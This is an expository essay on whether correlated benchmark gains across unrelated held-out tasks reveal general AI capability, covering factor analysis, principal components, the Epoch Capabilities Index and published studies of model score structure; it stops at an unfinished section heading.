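# Detecting general capability from correlated progress on unrelated held-out tasks

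## The inference from shared progress to general capability

General capability in an AI model is an ability that improves performance on many tasks, including tasks the model was not trained on. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they usually infer it from the fact that scores on different tasks tend to rise together from one model to the next. Scores could also rise together because the developer trained the newer model separately on each task or on similar ones. The distinction matters because a model with more general capability should also be better at tasks that nobody has thought to test, some of them dangerous, while a model with many separately trained skills may not be.

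The invented figures below are the percentages of problems that two successive models from one developer solve.

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 41 | 63 |
| Repairing faults in software | 35 | 58 |
| Reading wiring diagrams | 28 | 44 |
| Solving cryptic crosswords | 22 | 37 |

All four scores go up, although the tasks have little obvious in common. Model B may be more capable in general, or the developer may have paid mathematicians, programmers, electricians and crossword setters to write practice material and trained Model B on all of it. The table fits either explanation, or a mixture of both, equally well.

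### Benchmarks, training and held-out data

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can be compared. Developers use benchmarks both while building a model and after releasing it. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Nathan Lambert says that AI companies "hillclimb" on about 50 prioritised evaluations, adjusting the training to raise those scores, and report some of the public ones at the end. A published score therefore often measures something the developer was trying to improve.

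The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the network gradually learns patterns that apply across them. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines. One post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, the model can train on a very large scale without a person grading its outputs.

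That practice often takes place in a training environment, a simulated workspace with tasks and an automatic grader. A benchmark for AI agents has the same parts. Lambert notes that developers increasingly use the same code to train models and to measure them.

The traditional safeguard against a misleading score is to use held-out items, which are test questions that the developer keeps out of training. Contamination occurs when these questions or close equivalents slip into training, and the model may then score well by recalling answers. Holding out the items prevents contamination but not targeted training, because the developer can still train on thousands of other questions of the same kind.

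Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much protection held-out items give. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's official training questions and another on its official test questions, then compared the two copies on the test. On HeadQA, a set of questions from healthcare examinations, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 52.2% before this training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 75.2% when it used the training questions and to 75.6% when it used the test questions. With supervised fine-tuning, the copy that learned from worked solutions to the training questions reached only 35.5%, compared with 52.2% for the copy that learned from the test. So a gain of 23 points on unseen questions can come entirely from training on similar ones, at least under reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

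A held-out task is a stronger safeguard, because the developer keeps every example of that kind of task out of training. In the invented table, that would mean training on no cryptic crosswords at all, not just excluding the ones in the test. But a developer who knows that a crossword test exists has a reason to train for it. The essay *Does "generalization" generalize?* argues that developers can now optimise for a benchmark from its description alone, since people and models can produce fresh data that matches it. This is the reason for the interest in undisclosed tasks, whose existence and nature developers do not know. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the blind-test programme at NIST, the US standards agency, hides the test data but announces the area of testing, beginning with models that handle both images and text. The test items are therefore held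 out, but developers can still prepare for the kind of task.

### The deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI named the two explanations in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He started from the finding that a single dimension accounts for much of the variation in models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, and described two worlds in which this would be true.

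In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on superficially unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and improving each takes unrelated work. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

Both worlds have precedents. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Its successor AlphaZero used one method for several games, but *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026) points out that DeepMind trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go, each from random starting values. That was DeepMind's choice, and a single copy trained on all three might have gained from the mixture. Burnham's example of the other world is early large language models.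 Training them to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text made them better than specialised programs at one language task after another.

Ordinary benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, and a little notation shows why. Let *e*ⱼ be the work that a developer puts into task *j* between one model and the next, and let *t*ᵢⱼ be the number of points that each unit of that work adds on task *i*. Treating the effects as simply additive, the gain on task *i* is

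Δ*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ *e*ⱼ

In the contingent world, work on one task does nothing for any other, so *t*ᵢⱼ is zero unless *i* and *j* are the same task, and the gain reduces to *t*ᵢᵢ*e*ᵢ. In the deep world, all work feeds one ability. If that ability grows by *G* in total and task *i* has sensitivity *b*ᵢ to it, the gain is *b*ᵢ*G*. If the developer works on every task in the table, every *e* is positive, so both expressions are positive in every row and every score rises in either world. Likewise, a richer developer that spends more on every task than other companies do will lead on every task, whether or not the tasks share an ability.

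If the developer has done no work on task *i* (*e*ᵢ = 0), the expression for the contingent world predicts no gain on that task, while the expression for the deep world still predicts a gain of *b*ᵢ*G*.

Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension that the familiar benchmarks share. The result favours the deep world if models that lead on mathematics and coding also lead on the unusual task, in the same order and by similar margins, and the contingent world if their order on that task is unrelated to their order elsewhere.

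He saw two obstacles. Outsiders do not know which tasks are unusual for a model, because they do not know what was in its training data. He also suspected that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention than others. This would bias a collection of unusual benchmarks towards the contingent answer, since an odd task on which the leading models came out ahead, as expected, would get little attention.

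Burnham leaned slightly towards the contingent world. Anthropic had built its Claude models to excel at coding and at acting as agents, but they turned out unexceptional at advanced mathematics. He considered this weak evidence that skills do not spread far on their own. He thought progress could continue even in a contingent world, because developers might keep improving everything by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", a phrase he borrowed from the writer Steve Newman. This means making the training data cover almost any task a user might bring. Each improvement would then need its own investment, and general progress would continue only while developers could fund it.

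### The premises and the evidence for them

Set out in steps, the inference from co-movement to general capability has four premises:

1. The tasks are dissimilar.
2. The models had no training for them.
3. Scores on them rise together.
4. Nothing but a shared ability explains the shared rise.

If all four hold, general capability has grown. The second rules out direct training on the task, and the first rules out spillover from training on something similar. For example, a model that has never practiced crosswords may still have practiced anagrams a great deal.

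Subject matter is a poor guide to how dissimilar two tasks are. Competition mathematics and software repair, for example, both call for long chains of exact reasoning. Scores can reveal other unexpected similarities. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* grouped benchmarks by how similarly models perform on them, and put chess puzzles with software repair, website building and multi-step office work. But defining similarity by scores would make the inference circular. If tasks count as similar whenever their scores move together, dissimilar tasks can never show correlated progress, and the inference fails by definition. The evidence for dissimilarity has to come from the tasks themselves. One candidate is ADeLe, a method that rates how heavily any task draws on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's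 *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. Researchers could classify two tasks as dissimilar if their ratings were very different, before looking at any scores.

The best evidence that models had no training on a task would be the training data, but developers seldom release it. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the shortage of public information about how companies build their models as a main gap in the evidence, and Lambert observes that no company discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it worked to improve. The remaining evidence is indirect: the date a task was created, the secrecy around it, and developers' own statements. For example, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a 2026 news report, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws arose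 from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If true, this is a striking case of skill without targeted training, which supports the second premise. But finding flaws in software is closely related to writing software, so the first premise remains in doubt, and the case is weaker evidence for a deep world than it first appears.

The third premise is the easiest to check, since anyone with the scores can compute the correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 within a category, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. It warned that correlations tend to be higher when benchmarks cover models from a wide span of release dates. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank a mix of old and new models similarly. Comparing models of the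 same age is a stricter test, but the differences between them are smaller, and Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements as noise.

The fourth premise is that no other explanation exists, and evidence can support it only by eliminating rival explanations one at a time. The most obvious rival is developers' spending on every task. *Nobody is doing AI benchmarking right* rejects the idea that models merely absorb whichever narrow skills are in focus, but concedes that scores on narrow benchmarks are not enough to refute it. Other rivals have nothing to do with what the model has learned. Lambert reports that giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 three to five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, raised its score by 6 to 15 points. If testers gave Model B more time than Model A on all four invented tasks, all four scores could rise with no change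 in the model. An experimenter can eliminate that rival by fixing the time limit. The spending explanation is much harder to eliminate, because doing so requires either control of the training or a task the developer could not have known about.

### Between the two worlds

Few researchers defend either world in its pure form, and the notation above can describe many others. The quantities *t*ᵢⱼ describe transfer, which is how much training on one task improves performance on another. Transfer may be strong within a group of tasks and absent between groups. Models would then have a few broad abilities, perhaps one for formal reasoning and one for working with images, and a developer who trained for each of them would still produce a table in which every score rises.

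The *ADELE technical blog* objects to accounts with only one to three underlying abilities. It says that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, so a single dimension would be unsurprising. It also says that so few abilities are inconsistent with the "jagged" profile of current models, which excel at some hard tasks and fail at some easier ones. The first objection is a good one, but jaggedness counts against a single ability only where models have different strengths, so that one leads on mathematics and another on crosswords. If two models are both much better at mathematics than at crosswords, both have jagged profiles, but one number per model could still describe the whole difference between them.

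Transfer may also fade with distance. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone kept their other skills better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, but their gains outside mathematics were limited. Chen and colleagues found that transfer was uneven even within one mathematics benchmark. Models trained on its harder problems did well on the easier ones, but models trained on the easier problems struggled with the harder ones. Some transfer is negative. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and found that performance in mathematics and science was more susceptible to interference from training in other subjects than performance in logic and puzzles.

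These experiments used small models and narrow training, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks broader training changes the result. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he recalled that OpenAI's GPT-1, trained largely on fiction, generalised poorly to other kinds of text, and that generalisation came with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of web text. He expects the same to happen with reinforcement learning as companies add more kinds of task, and says Anthropic builds training environments to produce generalisation rather than to cover every skill. On this view, a developer could work on hundreds of separate tasks, as in the contingent world, and still produce a broad ability.

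Patel doubts it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described companies trying to "bake in" skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, which he thought would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, told him in another episode, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Models could do so and still transfer a good deal of what they learn from one task to another.

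The disagreement is thus about how different a task can be from the training data and still benefit from training, and one unusual benchmark tests only one degree of difference. If Model B improves on an undisclosed task that resembles crosswords, the gain may have come from training on similar tasks, but a failure to improve on a task unlike any other may still leave gains on everything in between. Testing the model on tasks with varying similarity to the likely training data would show where the gains stop.

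## How shared factors are extracted from scores

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. They then use methods that psychologists developed for tests of human ability to look for a few underlying quantities that could account for the pattern of scores. The calculation needs many models, because with only the two invented models from the previous section, any two tasks on which Model B beat Model A would correlate perfectly.

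### From scores to correlations

Raw percentages are hard to compare across tests, because 60% may be an excellent result on one test and a poor one on another. The analyst therefore standardises each test's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average. On a test with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a score of 63% becomes 1.3.

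Let *z*ᵢⱼ be the standardised score of model *i* on test *j*. With *n* models, the correlation between tests *j* and *h* is

*r*ⱼₕ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ *z*ᵢₕ

A model that scores above average on two tests, or below average on both, contributes positively to the correlation between them, so the correlation is close to 1 when the same models lead and trail on both tests. Calculating the correlation for every pair of tests gives the correlation matrix, a square table with 1s on the diagonal. If all the other entries are positive, the tests form a positive manifold.

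Standardising discards the averages, so the matrix would not change if every model gained ten points on every test. It describes only how the models in the table differ from one another, so it depends on which models are included. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) warns that companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing, so released models may not represent any wider population.

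### Principal components

Principal component analysis combines the standardised scores into weighted sums. If the squares of the weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1, the variance of the weighted sum is

*V* = Σⱼ Σₕ *w*ⱼ *w*ₕ *r*ⱼₕ

The first principal component is the weighted sum with the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The weights of every component satisfy

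Σₕ *r*ⱼₕ *w*ₕ = *λ* *w*ⱼ for every test *j*

The weights form an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue *λ* equals the variance of the component. Each of the *k* standardised tests has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to *k*, and *λ*/*k* is the component's share of the total variance.

Suppose we have two mathematics tests and two coding tests, where tests in the same subject correlate at 0.79 and tests in different subjects at 0.68. These were Epoch AI's median correlations within and across categories.

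| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Maths 2 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Coding 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Coding 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 3.15, so equal weights satisfy the equation with *λ* = 3.15. The other components contrast some tests with others.

| Component | Weights | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
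|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests together | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 3.15 | 79% |
| Mathematics against coding | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 0.43 | 11% |
| Maths 1 against Maths 2 | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 0.21 | 5% |
| Coding 1 against Coding 2 | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.21 | 5% |

The first component accounts for 79% of the variance, although the example has two groups of tests built into it. That percentage does not show the grouping, because the first eigenvalue would still be 3.15 if there were no groups and all six correlations equaled their average of about 0.717.

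The same reasoning works for any number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, each row of the matrix adds up to 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Equal weights therefore give a first eigenvalue of

*λ*₁ = 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

and every other eigenvalue is 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the first component takes 62.5% of the variance for four tests and about 51% for forty. As the number of tests grows, its share approaches *r* itself. A report that one component explains half the variance in a large set of similarly correlated benchmarks is therefore another way of reporting that they correlate at about 0.5.

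The first component also gives every test a positive weight, but this is uninformative because the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees it for any matrix of positive correlations. The formula for *V* shows why. If some weights were negative and others positive, making them all positive would turn every negative product *w*ⱼ*w*ₕ positive and, because every *r*ⱼₕ is positive, increase the variance. The weights that maximize the variance must therefore all have the same sign. None can be zero, since each is proportional to a sum of the others multiplied by positive correlations.

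A general component restates the positive correlations, so it adds no evidence of its own for general capability. Any reason to doubt that the correlations reflect a shared ability is also a reason to doubt that the component does. The pattern that remains after removing the component, such as the contrast between mathematics and coding in the example, is more informative.

### Factor models

A factor model is a hypothesis about where the scores come from. With a single factor it is

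*z*ᵢⱼ = *l*ⱼ *g*ᵢ + *s*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g*ᵢ is the model's level on the latent factor, and the loading *l*ⱼ is how strongly test *j* depends on that factor. The specific part, *s*ᵢⱼ, is whatever the model does reliably well or badly on this test alone, such as handling its answer format unusually well. The noise, *e*ᵢⱼ, would change if the tester ran the test again. Analysts cannot separate the specific part from the noise with only one score per model and test, so they usually merge the two into one error term.

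Kearns shows that principal component analysis amounts to a factor model with the error set to zero, apart from a restriction on the weights. It therefore treats all variance as shared, including the effects of one benchmark's odd phrasing, and some of those effects end up in the components. A factor model assigns them to the error term, which should give a cleaner estimate of the shared ability.

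A factor model can also be wrong in a way that a set of components cannot. If one factor accounts for everything the tests share, the correlation between any two of them must equal the product of their loadings:

*r*ⱼₕ = *l*ⱼ *l*ₕ

If a single factor explains the correlations among four tests, then *r*₁₂*r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃*r*₂₄, because both sides multiply the same four loadings. In the example, the left side is 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62 and the right side is 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46. A single factor therefore does not fit, even though the first principal component accounts for 79% of the variance.

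Adding a factor for each pair of tests makes the model reproduce the correlation matrix exactly, with the general factor accounting for 68% of each test's variance, the pair factor for 11% and error for 21%. A model with no general factor fits equally well if it has one ability for mathematics and another for coding, correlated at 0.86. Because both models imply the same correlations, the data cannot distinguish between them. The matrix also contains no information about causes, so it cannot show whether mathematics and coding overlap because of a single broader ability or because two abilities grew together.

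In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst estimates every loading from the data and then interprets the factors. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst sets some loadings to zero in advance, for example by assuming that the coding tests do not depend on the mathematics factor, and then checks how well the restricted model fits. This leaves less room to invent an explanation after seeing the results, but even when the model fits well, other models may fit equally well.

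Analysts must also decide how many factors to keep. Even a table of random numbers has some eigenvalues above 1, because chance produces small correlations. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, therefore compares the real eigenvalues with those from random data. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and averages their largest eigenvalues, their second-largest eigenvalues, and so on. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the random average for the same rank. Stricter versions use the 95th percentile instead of the average.

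For four tests and 100 models, the first two average eigenvalues from random data are roughly 1.2 and 1.1. The general component's eigenvalue of 3.15 is well above the first average, but the contrast between mathematics and coding has an eigenvalue of only 0.43, which is below the second. Parallel analysis would therefore report one dimension in data built from two groups. Adding more models would not help, because the eigenvalues must add up to 4, and if the first is 3.15, no other can reach 1. A variant that analyses only the variance the tests share can find the second dimension, given enough models. So when the first component is very large, a result of one dimension from parallel analysis is weak evidence that only one exists.

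### The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor models treat the relation between ability and score as a straight line, which cannot hold near 0% or 100%. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used it to put models and benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The expected score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

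score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*ⱼ(*C*ᵢ − *D*ⱼ)))

*C*ᵢ is the model's capability, *D*ⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*ⱼ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A 10-percentage-point rise in score can therefore represent different gains on the index, depending on the benchmark.

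Rearranging the equation shows its kinship with the factor model:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *α*ⱼ*C*ᵢ − *α*ⱼ*D*ⱼ

After this transformation, capability is the factor and the slope is the loading, so the index is a one-factor model by construction. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities, and say they chose one mainly for simplicity. The index's existence is therefore not evidence that one ability underlies the scores. Evidence for or against a single ability must come from how well the curve predicts the scores and from whether the residuals form a pattern, as they would if one company's models regularly scored above the prediction on coding.

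Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also computes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates the models' capabilities for each domain. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. The domain indexes therefore summarize the pattern in a model's residuals as its relative strengths across domains.

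Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to actual ones. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. The published index is the average of that range, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The fit uses only scores, not release dates or computing power, so any steady rise in the index over time comes from the scores.

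The choice of benchmarks affects the extracted factor. Each benchmark enters the fit as one column, however many questions it has. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two would almost double its weight. A collection with many mathematics benchmarks will therefore produce a "general" index that is weighted towards mathematics.

### Missing scores

Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible total. Ordinary principal component analysis needs a complete table, so the analyst must either drop the incomplete rows or fill the gaps. Kearns could drop them because only 181 of the 4,576 models lacked results and the gaps showed no relation to size, date or performance, but doing the same with Ho and colleagues' table would remove almost all the data.

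Filling in missing scores, or imputation, can inflate or weaken the correlations under study. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.68, every model has taken the first, and half the scores on the second are missing at random. If the analyst fills each gap with the second test's average, the correlation falls to 0.48, because the filled scores are all the same. If the analyst instead predicts each missing score from the first test, the correlation rises to 0.80, because the filled scores lie exactly on the line used to predict them. An analyst who fills a sparse table by assuming that models good at one task are good at others will therefore find a strong general factor that is partly a product of the filling. Adding realistic random scatter to the predictions reduces the problem.

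The item-response method avoids imputation by fitting the curve only to existing scores. It links models through shared benchmarks. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their scores on B connect all three benchmarks. These links are only as reliable as the overlapping scores, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%.

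Gaps are also rarely random. Developers may choose to report results that make their models look good, and Epoch AI tries to offset this bias with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Testers also seldom run old benchmarks on new models, so comparisons over several years depend on chains of intermediate models to link the old and new ones.

The problem grows with the number of abilities. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab fitted four abilities to a table with only 6% of its cells filled, to which it had added human test-takers. Repeated runs found different solutions because many combinations of abilities and loadings explained the scores equally well. The runs agreed on the four abilities only after the Lab added two assumptions. The first was that some groups of people rank above others on every ability, so experts could not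 fall below average humans. The second was that each new release in a family of models is likely to improve on the one before.

That second assumption is a reasonable way to stabilise estimates from sparse data, but it tends to raise a new model's estimate for an ability even when the model has no scores for it. The Lab recognised this for the ability behind older question-answering benchmarks, which nobody had run on the leading models, and left that ability out of its forecasts. Estimates that depend on this assumption therefore cannot count as independent evidence that abilities improve together.

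### Floors and ceilings

Random guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options per question, so even a very weak model does not score zero. Some item-response models therefore start the curve at a guessing floor, *c*, and multiply the rest of the curve by 1 − *c*. A benchmark may also have a ceiling below 100% if its answer key contains mistakes. If the curve has no such ceiling, a plateau in scores may make the remaining questions appear extremely hard. The Policy Lab's index has guessing floors but no ceilings, and the lab lists adding ceilings as an improvement to make.

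A score near 0% or 100% gives only a rough estimate of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains this by comparing a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive only over a certain range. The uncertainty in capability is the noise in the score divided by the steepness of the curve relating score to capability. That steepness is *α* × score × (1 − score), which is more than five times greater at 50% than at 95%. In the essay's example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, places a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, while a score of 95% places it at 176 ± 4.

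The essay assumes equal noise at all scores but warns that this is inaccurate at the extremes. Epoch AI's current method assumes that noise shrinks there, in proportion to the square root of score × (1 − score). On that assumption, the uncertainty at 95% would still be about 2.3 times that at 50%.

Floors and ceilings can also make one ability look like two. Suppose a single ability governs two easy tests and two hard ones. All the weaker models score near zero on the hard tests, and all the stronger models score near 100% on the easy tests. Each easy test will then correlate better with the other easy test than with the hard ones, and a linear factor analysis may report separate factors for the easy and hard tests, even though the tests differ only in difficulty. A curved model handles this better if its curve has roughly the right shape.

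### The units of the index

The index's zero and unit are chosen by convention, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and units, but within each scale a ten-degree rise is the same amount of warming from any starting temperature.

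Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that the index or any other measure of AI capability has such equal intervals, because the spacing depends on the curve chosen to relate capability to scores. If every capability *C* is replaced with a stretched value such as exp(*C*/50) and the formula is adjusted to match, the predicted scores and the order of the models stay the same, but gaps at the top of the scale become larger compared with gaps at the bottom. Only the decision that every benchmark should follow a logistic curve rules out the stretched scale, and no measurement of capability requires that decision.

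The data do not clearly favour the logistic curve either. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. But the choice of curve changes how much capability a given rise in score represents. Going from 50% to 73% takes the same increase in capability as going from 88% to 95% on a logistic curve, but about three times as much on the straight line.

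Combining many benchmarks can average out such distortions only if the distortions are independent. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* argues that the same pressures shape many benchmarks at once, so 20 that show one trend may amount to about three independent observations. Testers, for instance, have a common reason to build benchmarks that separate the current leading models. The essay also notes that a 20-point jump on a 300-question mathematics benchmark could reflect broad progress or one new skill that made 60 similar questions solvable.

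Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Lewis suggests that the change may come partly from the benchmarks, since many new ones appeared around that time and tested multi-step reasoning, a strength of the newest models. The acceleration may still be real, but the index alone cannot establish it.

Epoch AI accepts that other quantities need not rise in proportion to its index. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation. The time horizon is how long the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate would take a human. At that rate, a model with a horizon of 15 minutes would reach one hour after gaining 10 points and four hours after gaining 10 more. The second gain equals the first on the index but is four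 times as large in working time, and neither scale is a more correct measure of ability.

None of these changes of scale affects the order of the models or rank correlations. Researchers can therefore compare the order of the models in Burnham's proposed test with an unusual benchmark without choosing a unit, but whether the margins between the models are similar depends on the curve they choose.

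## What factor analyses of model scores have found

Researchers who compare AI models' scores on different tests almost always find positive correlations, averaging roughly 0.55 to 0.75. Their estimates of how many factors lie behind those correlations range from one to eight. Much of this variation comes from which models and tests they chose and how they analysed the scores.

### The early studies

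Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 29 models from 2020 to early 2023. The models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, had an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. The researchers chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances how well a factor model fits against how many factors it uses. They kept three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next words of a text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and their correlations with one another ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

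The three-factor model fitted poorly, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. A Bayesian analysis of the same scores produced a similar grouping, but it could not compensate for having so few models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while the next model scored 1.04 and most of the others scored below zero. A factor's variance is the average of the squared scores, so those two models account for 78% of it, and the reasoning factor largely separates two closely related models from the other 27.

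Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies. The test scores correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability. The researchers had expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, but fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and one narrower factor that the knowledge and reading tests shared. In people, a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

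The comparison with people probably overstates how unified the models' abilities were. Nine of the 12 scores came from parts of a single benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accepted that such similar tests might inflate the general factor, and noted that none of them measured spatial ability. They also noted that AI benchmarks have many more questions than human tests, which reduces noise and so raises correlations. Among their six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in people, but the gap is about half as large.

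### One factor or eight

Two recent studies used principal axis factoring, which analyses only the variance that tests share, but got very different results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

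The two teams used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which can miss further factors when the first is very large. Their first eigenvalue was about 7.7 out of 10, so a second factor would have needed more than half of the remaining 2.3 to be kept.

Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aimed to explain 85% of the variance. The eigenvalue cutoff is lenient when there are few models. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1, the largest about 3.2. The 85% target also increases the number of factors, because an analyst must keep adding them until the target is met, whether or not the last few are meaningful.

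Rotation widened the gap further. After extracting factors, an analyst may rotate them, which means replacing them with mixtures that are easier to interpret. The mixtures reproduce the correlations exactly as well as the original factors, so the scores give no basis for choosing between them. In the earlier example of two mathematics tests and two coding tests, the correlations were 0.79 within a subject and 0.68 between subjects. Two factors can account for these correlations if every test has a general loading *a* of 0.86, and the contrast loading *b* is 0.23 on mathematics and −0.23 on coding. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives each test the new loadings (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2.

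| | General factor | Contrast factor | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mathematics test | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Each coding test | 0.86 | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Portion of shared variance | 93% | 7% | 50% | 50% |

In this example, one general factor dominates before rotation, but afterwards there are a "mathematics" factor and a "coding" factor of equal size, although the scores are the same. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that makes each factor's loadings as unequal as possible, and varimax would produce the 45-degree solution here. It would also have spread any general factor in their data across all eight of the factors they found, so those eight factors are not evidence against a general factor. They did not test a structure with both a general factor and narrower ones.

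The eight factors describe that table of scores reliably. Removing 30% of the models at random, or any single task, barely changed them. They were less successful outside the table. Maimon and colleagues averaged each model's eight factor scores and compared the result with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the rank correlation was 0.73, but a plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86. The factors may also fit later generations of models less well. When the researchers fitted them to 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones, the average error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42.

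### Two readings of one leaderboard

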